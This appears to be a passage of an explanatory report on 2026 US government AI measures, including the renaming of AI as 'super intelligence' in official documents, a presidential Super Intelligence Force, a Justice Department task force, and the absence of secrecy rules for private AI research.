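In September President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, as ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains. The order did not tighten secrecy. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that, under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technology and leaves the security rules unchanged. The Pentagon renamed its AI office in November but continued its existing programmes.

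Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October, days after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

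The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the administration was worried about spying, and Clayton said publicly that companies and the government should be wary of it. But the force spent most of its first meeting, which Frudd describes in The Epoch Times, on other matters. It outlined a plan to carry out the voluntary accord that companies had signed in September, set up committees, asked the president's science advisers to study the risks, and arranged for the Labor Department to report regularly on jobs.

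The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases of misuse by foreign states, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can use existing law against someone who steals a company's methods, but not against a researcher who publishes her own.

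None of these measures made private AI research secret from creation, required researchers to submit papers for review, or set up the Manhattan Project-like programme that the commission had recommended in 2024. The public record can't rule out a classified programme, because the government could have started one without announcing it.
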